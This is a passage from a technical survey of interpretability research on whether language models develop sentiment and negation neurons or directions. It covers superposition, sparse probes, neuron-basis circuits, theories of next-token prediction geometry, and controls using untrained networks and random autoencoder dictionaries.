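Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, as both neurons do here. The example has as many neurons as properties, so the model could have given each property its own neuron. A model that stores more features than it has neurons can't do that, and *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), made this shortage of neurons the standard explanation of polysemantic neurons. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as linearly representing more features than the activations have dimensions. By that definition, the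 example has polysemantic neurons but no superposition.

A model could fit three features into two neurons by giving each feature a direction of length one, with the three directions at 120° to each other. When only the first feature is present, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a nonlinearity that turns negative values into zero removes the two errors. When the first two features are present together, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1, so the arrangement works well for features that rarely occur together. If models do this, we would expect it more for a rare feature like smugness than for negation, which is in a large share of sentences.

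*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that the residual stream stores extra features in superposition but the MLP neurons don't. One reason given is that the stream has much more need for compression, since GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons that all write to a stream with 768 components. Another is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

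If that is right, neurons and directions are not really competing answers. Each neuron $i$ adds its activation $a_i$ times a fixed vector $w_i$ to the stream, so the amount that an MLP adds along a sentiment direction $v$ is

$$v^\top \sum_i a_i w_i = \sum_i a_i\,(v^\top w_i)$$

Many neurons can contribute to this sum, each responding to a different pattern in the text. Neuron 1605 in GPT-2 small, which activates on "hesitate" in "I would not hesitate", would be one of them. Sentiment would then lie along a direction, even if every neuron that contributes to it responds to a narrow pattern that people can understand.

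### Sparse probes and repeated training runs

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues measured how many neurons it takes to detect a feature by training linear probes that could use only $k$ neurons and varying $k$. In the two-neuron example, such a probe would score 75% with $k = 1$ and 100% with $k = 2$. They tested over 100 features in seven Pythia base models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers represented many features, such as the compound "social security", through combinations of polysemantic neurons. Middle layers seemed to have dedicated neurons for some broader features, such as whether a text is in French. Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, though individual features varied.

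A dedicated neuron in one model might be an accident of that model's random starting weights. If next-token prediction generally produces sentiment neurons, they should reappear when researchers retrain the network from different starting weights, so testing the claim requires more than one model.

An untrained network is another useful control. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Different words already produce different activations in an untrained network, so a probe may be able to separate "good" from "bad" there. To show that training produced the distinction, an experiment has to find more in the trained network than the same method finds in an untrained one.

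In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues tested whether similar neurons recur in GPT-2 models from five training runs with different random seeds. They couldn't match neurons by number, because reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's predictions unchanged. Instead, they matched neurons by the correlation between their activations on 100 million tokens. Between 1 and 5% of neurons were universal, meaning that they had a close counterpart in the other runs. These were base models, so post-training can't explain the counterparts.

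In a model the size of GPT-2 small, 1 to 5% would be roughly 370 to 1,840 universal neurons. Many of these could track emotion or negation, but we can't tell from the percentage whether any of them do. There is some evidence that the review network's sentiment unit recurs across training runs, since two retrained copies also had a strongly predictive unit.

The other 95% or more of neurons may not be accidents either. A second training run could give the two-neuron layer one neuron for sentiment and one for food. The food neuron would have a correlation of about 0.95 with both neurons in the table, but the sentiment neuron's correlations with them would be only about 0.32 and −0.32. It would therefore match neither, even though both networks represent exactly the same two properties. A fairer test of whether training reliably produces the sentiment distinction would find a sentiment direction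 in each run and compare how the directions rank the same texts. In this example, the rankings would be identical.

### The return to neurons in 2026

By the time of the GPT-2 comparison, many researchers had moved from neurons to sparse autoencoders because they assumed neurons were too polysemantic to study directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on the base model Llama 3.1 8B, using subject–verb agreement, a task also used in the crosscoder studies.

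They gave each neuron a score for its influence on the choice:

$$\mathrm{score}(i) = \left(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the plural and singular versions of a sentence, and $m$ is the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. They computed the gradient on a version of the network with its nonlinear steps replaced by linear approximations, which made the scores less noisy. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons, fixed all the others at their average activations, and measured

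$$\mathrm{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{kept neurons}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{all neurons}) - m(\text{none})}$$

A faithfulness of 1 means that the kept neurons preserve the model's full preference for the right verb. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness on sentence pairs not used to select them. Ablating those 200 also removed nearly all of the preference. They make up at most 0.04% of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons, and the share may be smaller because Arora and colleagues counted a neuron separately at each token position. The same number of sparse-autoencoder features did no better.

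Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they used the MLP's output, which is already a mixture of all the neurons' fixed vectors, instead of the neurons' own activations. Switching to the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

This is strong evidence that a base model can make a specific distinction with few neurons. The neurons in the agreement circuit could still have other uses in other texts. Attention heads also kept running throughout, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism. Nobody has shown that negation or annoyance would need equally few neurons, and agreement seems simpler than either because it depends on one binary property of one noun.

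In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay about what individual neurons do in general. Cammarata examined the texts that activate neurons, the circuits around them, and how neurons change during training. Neurons in current models can take large positive or negative values, so the essay counts each sign as a separate "pole". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a post-trained model, it estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

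Much of the change comes from a different explanation for activations that seem unrelated. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A list of the texts that activate it would look arbitrary to someone who hadn't followed how it developed. In other cases, activations seemed unrelated because the tool that labelled the neurons used only earlier text. Its label for a *Titanic* neuron, for example, didn't reflect that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" would come next.

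The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as the essay acknowledges, and on whether weak activations count. This matters a lot for emotion and logic. A neuron that first responded to "not", and later also to "refuse" and to complaints in general, would have one job with related offshoots, but it would be a poor detector of either negation or annoyance.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) avoided part of this problem by examining what a neuron contributes to the output instead of only what activates it. They interpreted a neuron's fixed vector with the J-lens, a technique that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to identify the concepts a model is ready to put into words. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving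 neuron outputs to other layers.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an assistant model, activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. It is polysemantic judged by its inputs, but it adds "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts *at once* in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented something related to the fact.

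Their approach classifies neurons by their output, which changes what we should expect a logic neuron to look like. A neuron that promotes "Windows" after "not open source" counts as a Windows neuron, even if "not" helped to activate it. No single neuron has to represent negation, and the same is true of the autoencoder features that Zhou and colleagues found for such prompts.

Apart from the agreement experiment, these results come mainly from post-trained models. Shone and Dunlap compared fine-tuned models with their base versions and concluded that fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons acquired in pretraining. That makes it more likely that base models have similar neurons. They also compared neurons with directions on practical tasks. Neurons chosen without labelled examples steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers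 trained on labelled examples.

### How many neurons does one prediction need?

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, supplied more of the measurements behind Cammarata's essay. Tigges also led the work on sentiment directions in GPT-2. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a post-trained mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many small MLPs ("experts"), and a router selects a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

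Tigges, Kowal and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using the description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This was an easy test because the comparison passages were random text, most of which has nothing to do with the neuron's topic. A description such as "anger" could pass even if the neuron responds to every unpleasant emotion. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic, each responding to several unrelated things.

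The most detailed challenge to the sparsity result is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a pseudonymous researcher or group called inneratom-ai (2026). It measures how many neurons a model must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss, in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That number also rose in the three other families of models without mixture-of-experts layers, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

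The 92.2% figure also left out an expert that runs on every token. With that expert included, the Qwen model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, because a neuron that receives only a narrow range of tokens will seem selective.

These numbers are compatible with the 200-neuron agreement circuit, because agreement concerns the difference between two logits on one kind of sentence, whereas the loss depends on the probability of the actual next token in all kinds of text. They are also compatible with the 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai has not yet tested, because a model could use 286,000 neurons on a token and each could have a clear function. But the numbers make it unlikely that one neuron determines a typical prediction. In the soup sentence, even a perfectly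 selective annoyance neuron would be one of a great many that affect the probability of "left".

### Do emotion and logic neurons overlap?

Some neurons may be both emotion-sensitive and logic-sensitive. Neuron 1605 responds to a negated word and writes along the sentiment direction, but one example doesn't show how common such neurons are.

*Causally Active, Not Decorative* (Henry, 2026), a blog post, compares emotion and logic within the same models. It covers 17 concepts, including sentiment and negation, in 28 models. For each concept, Henry found the layer where it separates most clearly from its opposite and a layer where its direction stops rotating. Removing the direction where it stops rotating suppressed the concept more than removing it at the layer of clearest separation in 304 of 442 combinations of model and concept. In GPT-2 XL, a base model, removing the negation direction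 at the layer of clearest separation left 59% of the original separation, while removing it where it stops rotating left 31%.

These results are about layers and directions, and neither determines which neurons two concepts share. In the two-neuron example, the food direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ is perpendicular to the sentiment direction, yet both neurons carry both properties.

A researcher could test overlap directly by selecting the neurons most sensitive to emotion and those most sensitive to negation, then counting how many are in both sets. If the sets have $a$ and $b$ members out of $N$ neurons, random selection would give an average overlap of $ab/N$. For two sets of 500 in GPT-2 small, that is about 7 neurons. The average rises to about 81 if both sets come entirely from one layer of 3,072 neurons, so an actual overlap of 40 could be well above chance or well below it, depending on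 which layers the neurons come from. The random sets therefore need to have the same number of neurons from each layer as the real sets, and preferably neurons that fire about as often.

Changing "good" to "not good" alters both the logic and the tone of a sentence, so a neuron that tracks only tone could end up in both sets. The texts would therefore need to include sentences with negation but little emotion, such as "The bus was not blue," and sentences with emotion but no negation, such as "The soup was awful." A neuron that responds to negation in both emotional and neutral sentences is a much better candidate for the logic set.

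Even a well-controlled count would show only that the two properties affect the same neurons. It would be more informative to ablate each set and measure the effect on both abilities. If ablating the emotion neurons impairs predictions of how an annoyed customer behaves but not the choice of "dog" over "frog", and ablating the negation neurons does the reverse, the model processes emotion and negation at least partly separately. If either ablation impairs both abilities, the experimenter should also test subject–verb agreement, because the ablated neurons may matter for all of the model's predictions.

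## Why next-token prediction would produce them

A sentiment neuron or a negation circuit can be a by-product of next-token prediction in three senses. It may be *useful*, meaning that training produced it because it lowers prediction error. It may be *incidental*, meaning that it follows from the text or the architecture and would exist whether or not it helped prediction. Or it may be *imposed* by the analyst's method, meaning that the method returns something that looks like a sentiment neuron from almost any network.

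| Explanation | Results that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Useful | Removing the distinction raises prediction error mostly on the words it helps to predict. A second model, trained on text altered so that the distinction predicts nothing, doesn't develop it. |
| Incidental | The second model develops the distinction anyway, or an untrained network already has it. |
| Imposed | The method finds equally convincing units after someone shuffles the labels or replaces the learned directions with random ones. |

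None of the experiments described so far trained such a second model for sentiment or negation, so the evidence is less direct than it could be. The three explanations can also each account for part of the same finding. In the review network, tracking sentiment probably helped prediction. The sentiment information may have become concentrated in one unit by an accident of the architecture or the starting weights, and the classifier's L1 penalty hid other units that carried the same information.

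### What polarity is worth in bits

Suppose that positive and negative reviews are equally common. At some point in a review, the next word is "great" with probability 0.40 if the review is positive and 0.05 if it is negative. A model that can't tell the two kinds apart does best by giving "great" a probability of (0.40 + 0.05)/2 = 0.225 every time. The average cost in bits of predicting whether an event with probability $p$ will happen is

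$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The model without polarity information has an average loss of $H(0.225) = 0.769$ bits. With that information, the loss is $H(0.40) = 0.971$ bits in positive reviews and $H(0.05) = 0.286$ bits in negative ones. The average is then 0.629 bits, which is 0.14 bits lower.

The full saving at that position is at least this large, because polarity also changes the odds of "terrible", "refund" and many other words. But at most positions, such as the one before "of" in "out of", there is almost no saving. If a position like the one in the example came up once every 100 bytes, the saving would be 0.0014 bits per byte, about 0.1% of the 1.12 bits per byte that the review network needed. Such a small saving may be one reason networks with little training text developed no sentiment unit.

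The same calculation works for negation. Suppose the probability of "great" now depends on whether an earlier verdict was "good", "bad", "not good" or "not bad". "Good" and "bad" are equally common, "not" appears in a tenth of cases, and, for simplicity, "not bad" is as positive as "good".

| What the model tracks | Probability it gives "great" | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.225 | 0 |
| Only whether "not" is present | 0.225 | 0 |
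| Only the adjective | 0.365 after "good", 0.085 after "bad" | 0.086 bits |
| Both, correctly combined | 0.40 or 0.05 | 0.141 bits |

Detecting "not" doesn't reduce the prediction loss here until another part of the network combines it with the adjective. Tracking the adjective alone immediately gives 61% of the full reduction. A model trained on such text would probably learn the adjective first and correct for "not" later, which is the order the OLMo 2 checkpoints suggest.

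### Why the saving does not dictate a neuron or a direction

The loss depends only on the probabilities a model gives, and many internal arrangements give the same ones. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, makes this precise for the last step of a model, where the logit of token $v$ is $E_v^\top h$. Here $h$ is the final activation and $E_v$ is the token's output vector. For any invertible matrix $A$,

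$$\left((A^{-1})^\top E_v\right)^\top (A h) = E_v^\top h$$

If polarity lay in a single component of $h$, a suitable rotation $A$ could spread it over hundreds of components without changing any prediction. The nonlinear function that acts on each unit can still make polarity more likely to lie in individual units, but that effect comes from the architecture, not the objective.

The output step does require something linear. For any two words $u$ and $v$,

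$$(E_u - E_v)^\top h = \log\frac{p(u)}{p(v)}$$

If the odds of "great" against "terrible" depend on polarity, the final activation has to differ between positive and negative reviews along $E_{\text{great}} - E_{\text{terrible}}$. The odds of "stayed" against "left" similarly require a difference along another direction, but the loss doesn't require the two directions to be the same. It also doesn't require such differences in earlier layers or at commas, where the model could store polarity in any form that later layers can decode.

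### Which words follow which contexts

*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) uses a table of which words follow which contexts to derive why many pairs of words would share a sentiment direction. The table $S$ has a row for each word and a column for each distinct context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training text, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting each column's average from its entries gives a centred table $\tilde S$.

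They replace the network with a simpler model that can assign any vector to each context and any vector to each word. They then find the vectors that minimise the next-token loss plus a small penalty on length. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the matrix of logits approaches

$$L \approx L^{\mathrm{in}} + R\,L^{\mathrm{mm}}$$

where $R$ grows without limit. $L^{\mathrm{mm}}$ separates the words that follow a context from those that never do, and depends only on $S$. $L^{\mathrm{in}}$ sets the relative frequencies of the words that do follow it. Because $R\,L^{\mathrm{mm}}$ comes to dominate, it determines the angles between the vectors, and $\tilde S$ is a good approximation to its pattern.

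Suppose, for example, that three favourable contexts, such as "The soup was good, so Anna", precede only "stayed" and "smiled". Three unfavourable ones precede only "left" and "complained". Every entry of $\tilde S$ is then +½ or −½, and the whole table reduces to one pattern:

$$\tilde S = \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\-1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&-1&-1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The model learns to represent polarity along a single direction, with favourable contexts on one side and unfavourable ones on the other, even though it is trained without polarity labels.

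Zhao and colleagues compared their predictions with the vectors of a four-layer transformer trained on simplified children's stories, which contained 104 distinct words and about 400 distinct contexts. The similarities among the network's vectors looked much like the predicted ones.

The theory fits the "great" example less well, because "great" follows both kinds of review, but at different rates. Contexts with the same set of possible next words point in the same direction, regardless of how often each word occurs. The difference between 0.40 and 0.05 remains in $L^{\mathrm{in}}$, and the model can still use it, but it doesn't shape the dominant geometry. In a real corpus, a word that rarely follows a context will often be missing from that context's column by chance, so rates can still affect $\tilde S$ indirectly.

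*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) uses singular value decomposition to split $\tilde S$ into patterns like the one above, which it calls concepts. A concept's singular value $\sigma_k$ measures how much of the table it accounts for, and in the paper's analysis the model learns the concept at a time proportional to $1/\sigma_k$. The model therefore first learns the distinctions that affect many words and contexts.

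Single concepts usually had no clear meaning. Combining the signs of the top five to seven gave recognisable groups of words, such as past-tense verbs in the children's stories, and months, numbers, and prepositions with conjunctions in encyclopedia text. Zhao and Thrampoulidis note that the groups from these simplified corpora were mainly grammatical. "And" and "or" can belong to the same group because similar text precedes them, so the grouping doesn't show that a model distinguishes their logical meanings. A combination of signs picks out a region of the space instead of a direction, so the theory gives no general reason to expect one direction for sentiment.

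Both papers rely on strong idealisations:

- The model can give every context any vector it likes. The theory therefore doesn't explain how a network handles a sentence it has never seen. A model that can simply assign a vector to "The soup was not good, so Anna" has no need to combine "not" with "good".
- The vectors have at least as many components as there are words in the vocabulary. GPT-2 small has 768 components and about 50,000 tokens.
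- Training continues until the loss is as low as the training text allows. Most long contexts occur only once in a corpus, so this would mean memorising the word that followed each of them.
- The proof about the order of learning uses squared error instead of the cross-entropy loss that language models minimise.

### Words that come after similar text

Wang asks instead which words should get similar vectors. Let $\Gamma(u,v)$ measure how different the contexts of words $u$ and $v$ are:

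$$\Gamma(u,v) = 1 - \sum_c \sqrt{p(c \mid u)\,p(c \mid v)}$$

It is 0 if the two words occur after exactly the same contexts in the same proportions, and 1 if they share none. Let $d$ be the distance between the words' output vectors and $\epsilon$ the model's average prediction error, measured from the true next-token probabilities. Wang proves that

$$\sqrt{1-e^{-b^2d^2/8}} - r \;\le\; \sqrt{\Gamma(u,v)} \;\le\; \sqrt{1-e^{-B^2d^2/8}} + r, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{\min(p(u),\,p(v))}}$$

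where $b$ and $B$ are constants that depend on the model. When prediction is accurate enough for $r$ to be small, words with similar contexts must have vectors close together, and words with different contexts must have vectors further apart.

In the review example, 8 of every 9 occurrences of "great" are in positive reviews. If 8 of every 9 occurrences of "terrible" are in negative reviews, and the contexts differ only in polarity, $\Gamma$ is 0.37, so the two words need different vectors. If the earlier text contained no clue to polarity, $\Gamma$ would be 0, and a perfect predictor would give both words the same vector. Reviews usually do contain clues, which is one way the choice of corpus in 2017 could have mattered.

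This also suggests how a shared direction could arise. Suppose that a set of positive words have nearby output vectors with average $\bar E_+$, and a set of negative words have nearby vectors with average $\bar E_-$. Then

$$\log\frac{p(\text{a positive word})}{p(\text{a negative word})} \approx (\bar E_+ - \bar E_-)^\top h + \text{constant}$$

Under this approximation, a single direction predicts the tone of the next word, and a linear probe can find it. Wang uses a similar argument to derive conditions under which linear probes work well. But the approximation holds only if the words in each set follow similar text. That is plausible for "great" and "excellent", but much less so for "great" and "stayed", which rarely fit the same grammatical slot.

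The theorem's guarantee is weak for rare words. Because $\sqrt{\Gamma}$ can't exceed 1, the bounds rule nothing out once the error $\epsilon$ reaches the probability of the rarer word. Many emotion words may make up one token in 100,000, and for these the bounds are informative only if the error is below 0.00001 nats per token. Wang also assumes that training finds the best solution and, for most of the analysis, that data is unlimited.

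Wang's simulation used 48 tokens in 16 groups of three synonyms, with a rule that made each token depend on the previous three. A small transformer was trained on 500,000 examples without group labels, but the distances between its group vectors had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences between the groups' contexts. The lowest prediction error Wang reports for the trained models, 0.074, exceeds the average token probability of 0.021, so the theorem guaranteed nothing for a typical pair. The relationship evidently holds well beyond the conditions of the proof, at least in this artificial language.

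### How much logic language modelling rewards

These theories describe which words and contexts should be similar, not how a network computes with "and" or "not". Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, approached that question by building logical operations into the MLP. Each special unit computes two values between 0 and 1, $A$ and $B$, and outputs

$$A \cdot B \quad\text{("A and B")}, \qquad A\,(1-B) \quad\text{("A and not B")}$$

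If $B$ stays near ½ regardless of the text, both outputs are about half of $A$, and the unit has become a detector of one feature. The amount of two-input logic in a unit can therefore change during training.

Oskin gave a quarter of each MLP's capacity to such units in a 125-million-parameter model trained only on next-token prediction. The model predicted text almost as well as an ordinary model of the same size, with a perplexity of 18.36 compared with 18.32. But the average of $A \cdot B$ in the first layer fell from 0.195 early in training to 0.087 after two passes through the data.

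Oskin then trained small networks of the same units to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, a task called parity. In 15 runs with strings of 7 to 9 bits, the share of units doing two-input logic rose from 0.006 just before the network learned the task to 0.475 when it did. Oskin concludes that a network keeps the logic that helps it do its task.

The contrast makes sense, because working out a verdict through several negations is a parity problem, in which each negation flips the verdict, as "not" flips "bad" in "not bad". Ordinary text requires this only occasionally, and in the example above the adjective alone accounts for most of the improvement in prediction.

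The language-model figure, however, is an average activation, while the parity figure is a share of units. After one pass through the text, the first layer's average $A \cdot B$ was 0.134, close to the product of the average $A$ and the average $B$ (0.286 × 0.484 = 0.138). The average $A \cdot B$ may therefore mostly reflect how active $A$ is, and it would fall if $A$ became more selective, even if the units computed as much logic as before.

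Architecture also affects the outcome. In another version, Oskin added units that remember whether a feature occurred recently:

$$E_t = \max(M_t,\; \gamma E_{t-1})$$

Here $M_t$ is the feature's strength at the current token and $\gamma$ is a learned rate of forgetting. The training text and objective were the same, but the logic signal now moved to deeper layers instead of fading. The average of $A \cdot B$ fell from 0.059 to 0.037 in layer 0 and rose from 0.011 to 0.018 in layer 9. Some of the new units responded to a comparative such as "larger" and helped to predict "than" a token or two later. Usefulness is a plausible explanation for these units, since each helps with a specific prediction.

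Supplying a negation operation did not make the first model better at negation. It scored 0.790 on a grammar test, compared with 0.823 for the ordinary model and 0.810 for the version with memory. Constructions that depend on negation were among the first model's weakest. Each of these language-model results comes from a single training run.

Oskin's ablations also support the view that the loss doesn't favor individual neurons. Disabling a unit that separated function words from content words changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats. Removing the direction for the same distinction from the first layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of equal length. The random direction probably carried less of the activation, as in the Qwen emotion experiments, so 148 is likely an overestimate of the direction's importance.

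### What word counts can explain

Sceptics can point out that capturing valence doesn't require a language model. *Predicting Lexical Norms* estimates people's ratings of valence and arousal from counts of which words occur together in 79 million tokens of Dutch. According to *subs2vec*, a study of word embeddings trained on subtitles, earlier researchers predicted such ratings for English with a linear map from embeddings. Hollowell cites earlier work in which valence, but not arousal, was among the leading components of static word embeddings.

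The base Gemma model had the same pattern. In a follow-up, Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, repeated the analysis on six Gemma 2 models, with base and instruction-tuned versions at three sizes. The embedding tables alone gave correlations of 0.48 to 0.51 with human ratings of valence, and 0.12 to 0.18 with ratings of arousal, none of them significant. About two-thirds of the way through the layers, the base models reached these values:

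| Base model | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Only the 27B model is a clear example of training on next-token prediction. Google trained the two smaller ones to match a larger model's predictions, a method called distillation. Instruction tuning slightly raised the correlation for valence and lowered the one for arousal, with both changes within the margins Hollowell had set in advance.

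Gemma learned its embedding table through training, so the valence in the table isn't evidence against the useful explanation. Wang's theorem even gives a reason to expect it. But some of the 0.48 may come from the stories alone. The table gives each emotion $e$ a vector that is an average over the words in its stories, $m_e = \sum_v f_e(v)\,E_v$, where $f_e(v)$ is the frequency of word $v$. If the $E_v$ were random vectors of equal length, then

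$$m_e^\top m_{e'} \approx c \sum_v f_e(v)\,f_{e'}(v)$$

for some constant $c$. Two emotions would get similar vectors whenever their stories used the same words, even if the model had learned nothing. Repeating the analysis with a random table would show how much of the 0.48 this accounts for. Shared vocabulary is a less likely explanation for arousal, which the embeddings hardly show.

### What untrained networks and random dictionaries can explain

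In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders need a trained model. They fitted autoencoders to Pythia base models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to predict which tokens activated each feature. In the larger models, these predictions scored similarly for trained and random networks.

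This is likely because even a random network gives each token its own consistent vector. In a control that replaced each token's vector with fresh random noise at each occurrence, the scores fell to about chance.

Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while features from random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few. They stress that their results don't rule out autoencoders finding learned features in trained models. A feature for the word "not" therefore proves very little about whether a model has learned logic, and one that responds similarly to "not good" and "bad" would be much better evidence.

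An autoencoder can also score nearly as well as a normal one when its dictionary is partly random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but fixed some of the autoencoder's weights at random values or kept its directions close to random ones. On Gemma 2 2B, these versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of whether a few features can identify concepts such as sentiment.

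With 73,728 autoencoder directions, some will line up with sentiment by chance, so a good match doesn't show that the model uses that direction. In one of the restricted versions, though, the directions were only partly random. Training could move each one until its cosine similarity with its starting direction fell to 0.8, so training could determine up to 36% of its squared length.

Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial data from 3,200 known features. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder they tried explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, the most frequent ones. A rare feature such as smugness would be easy to miss under these conditions.

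### Which results survive

The table applies these objections to some of the main findings from models without post-training.

| Finding | Could word tone or word counts explain it? | Could an untrained network show it? |
|---|---|---|
| One unit separates positive from negative reviews | Largely | Unlikely, since networks trained on too few reviews had no such unit |
| Removing the sentiment direction at commas makes Pythia misjudge reviews | In part, because commas could hold a running total of word tone | No |
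| Gemma's emotion vectors line up with valence | In large part | Possibly in part |
| Gemma's emotion vectors line up with arousal | Unlikely | Unlikely, but a direct test is needed |
| Llama changes its answer from "frog" to "dog" after "not an amphibian" | Not by adding fixed word associations | No |
| Gemma's choice of fact depends on heads that read "and" or "or" | No, since only the connective changed | No |
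| Autoencoder features promote "Windows" after "not open source" | Possibly | Possibly |

The most convincing experiments change one word and then intervene on the model's answer. An untrained network gives no meaningful answers, so it can't reproduce an effect on them. For the same reason, the experiments on "and", "or" and "not" are more convincing than most of the work on emotion.

If a distinction survives these controls, training produced it and the model uses it. To show that it also helps predict the next word, as in the 0.14-bit example, a researcher would have to remove it while running a base model on ordinary reviews, then compare the rise in loss on words like "great" with the rise on words like "of".
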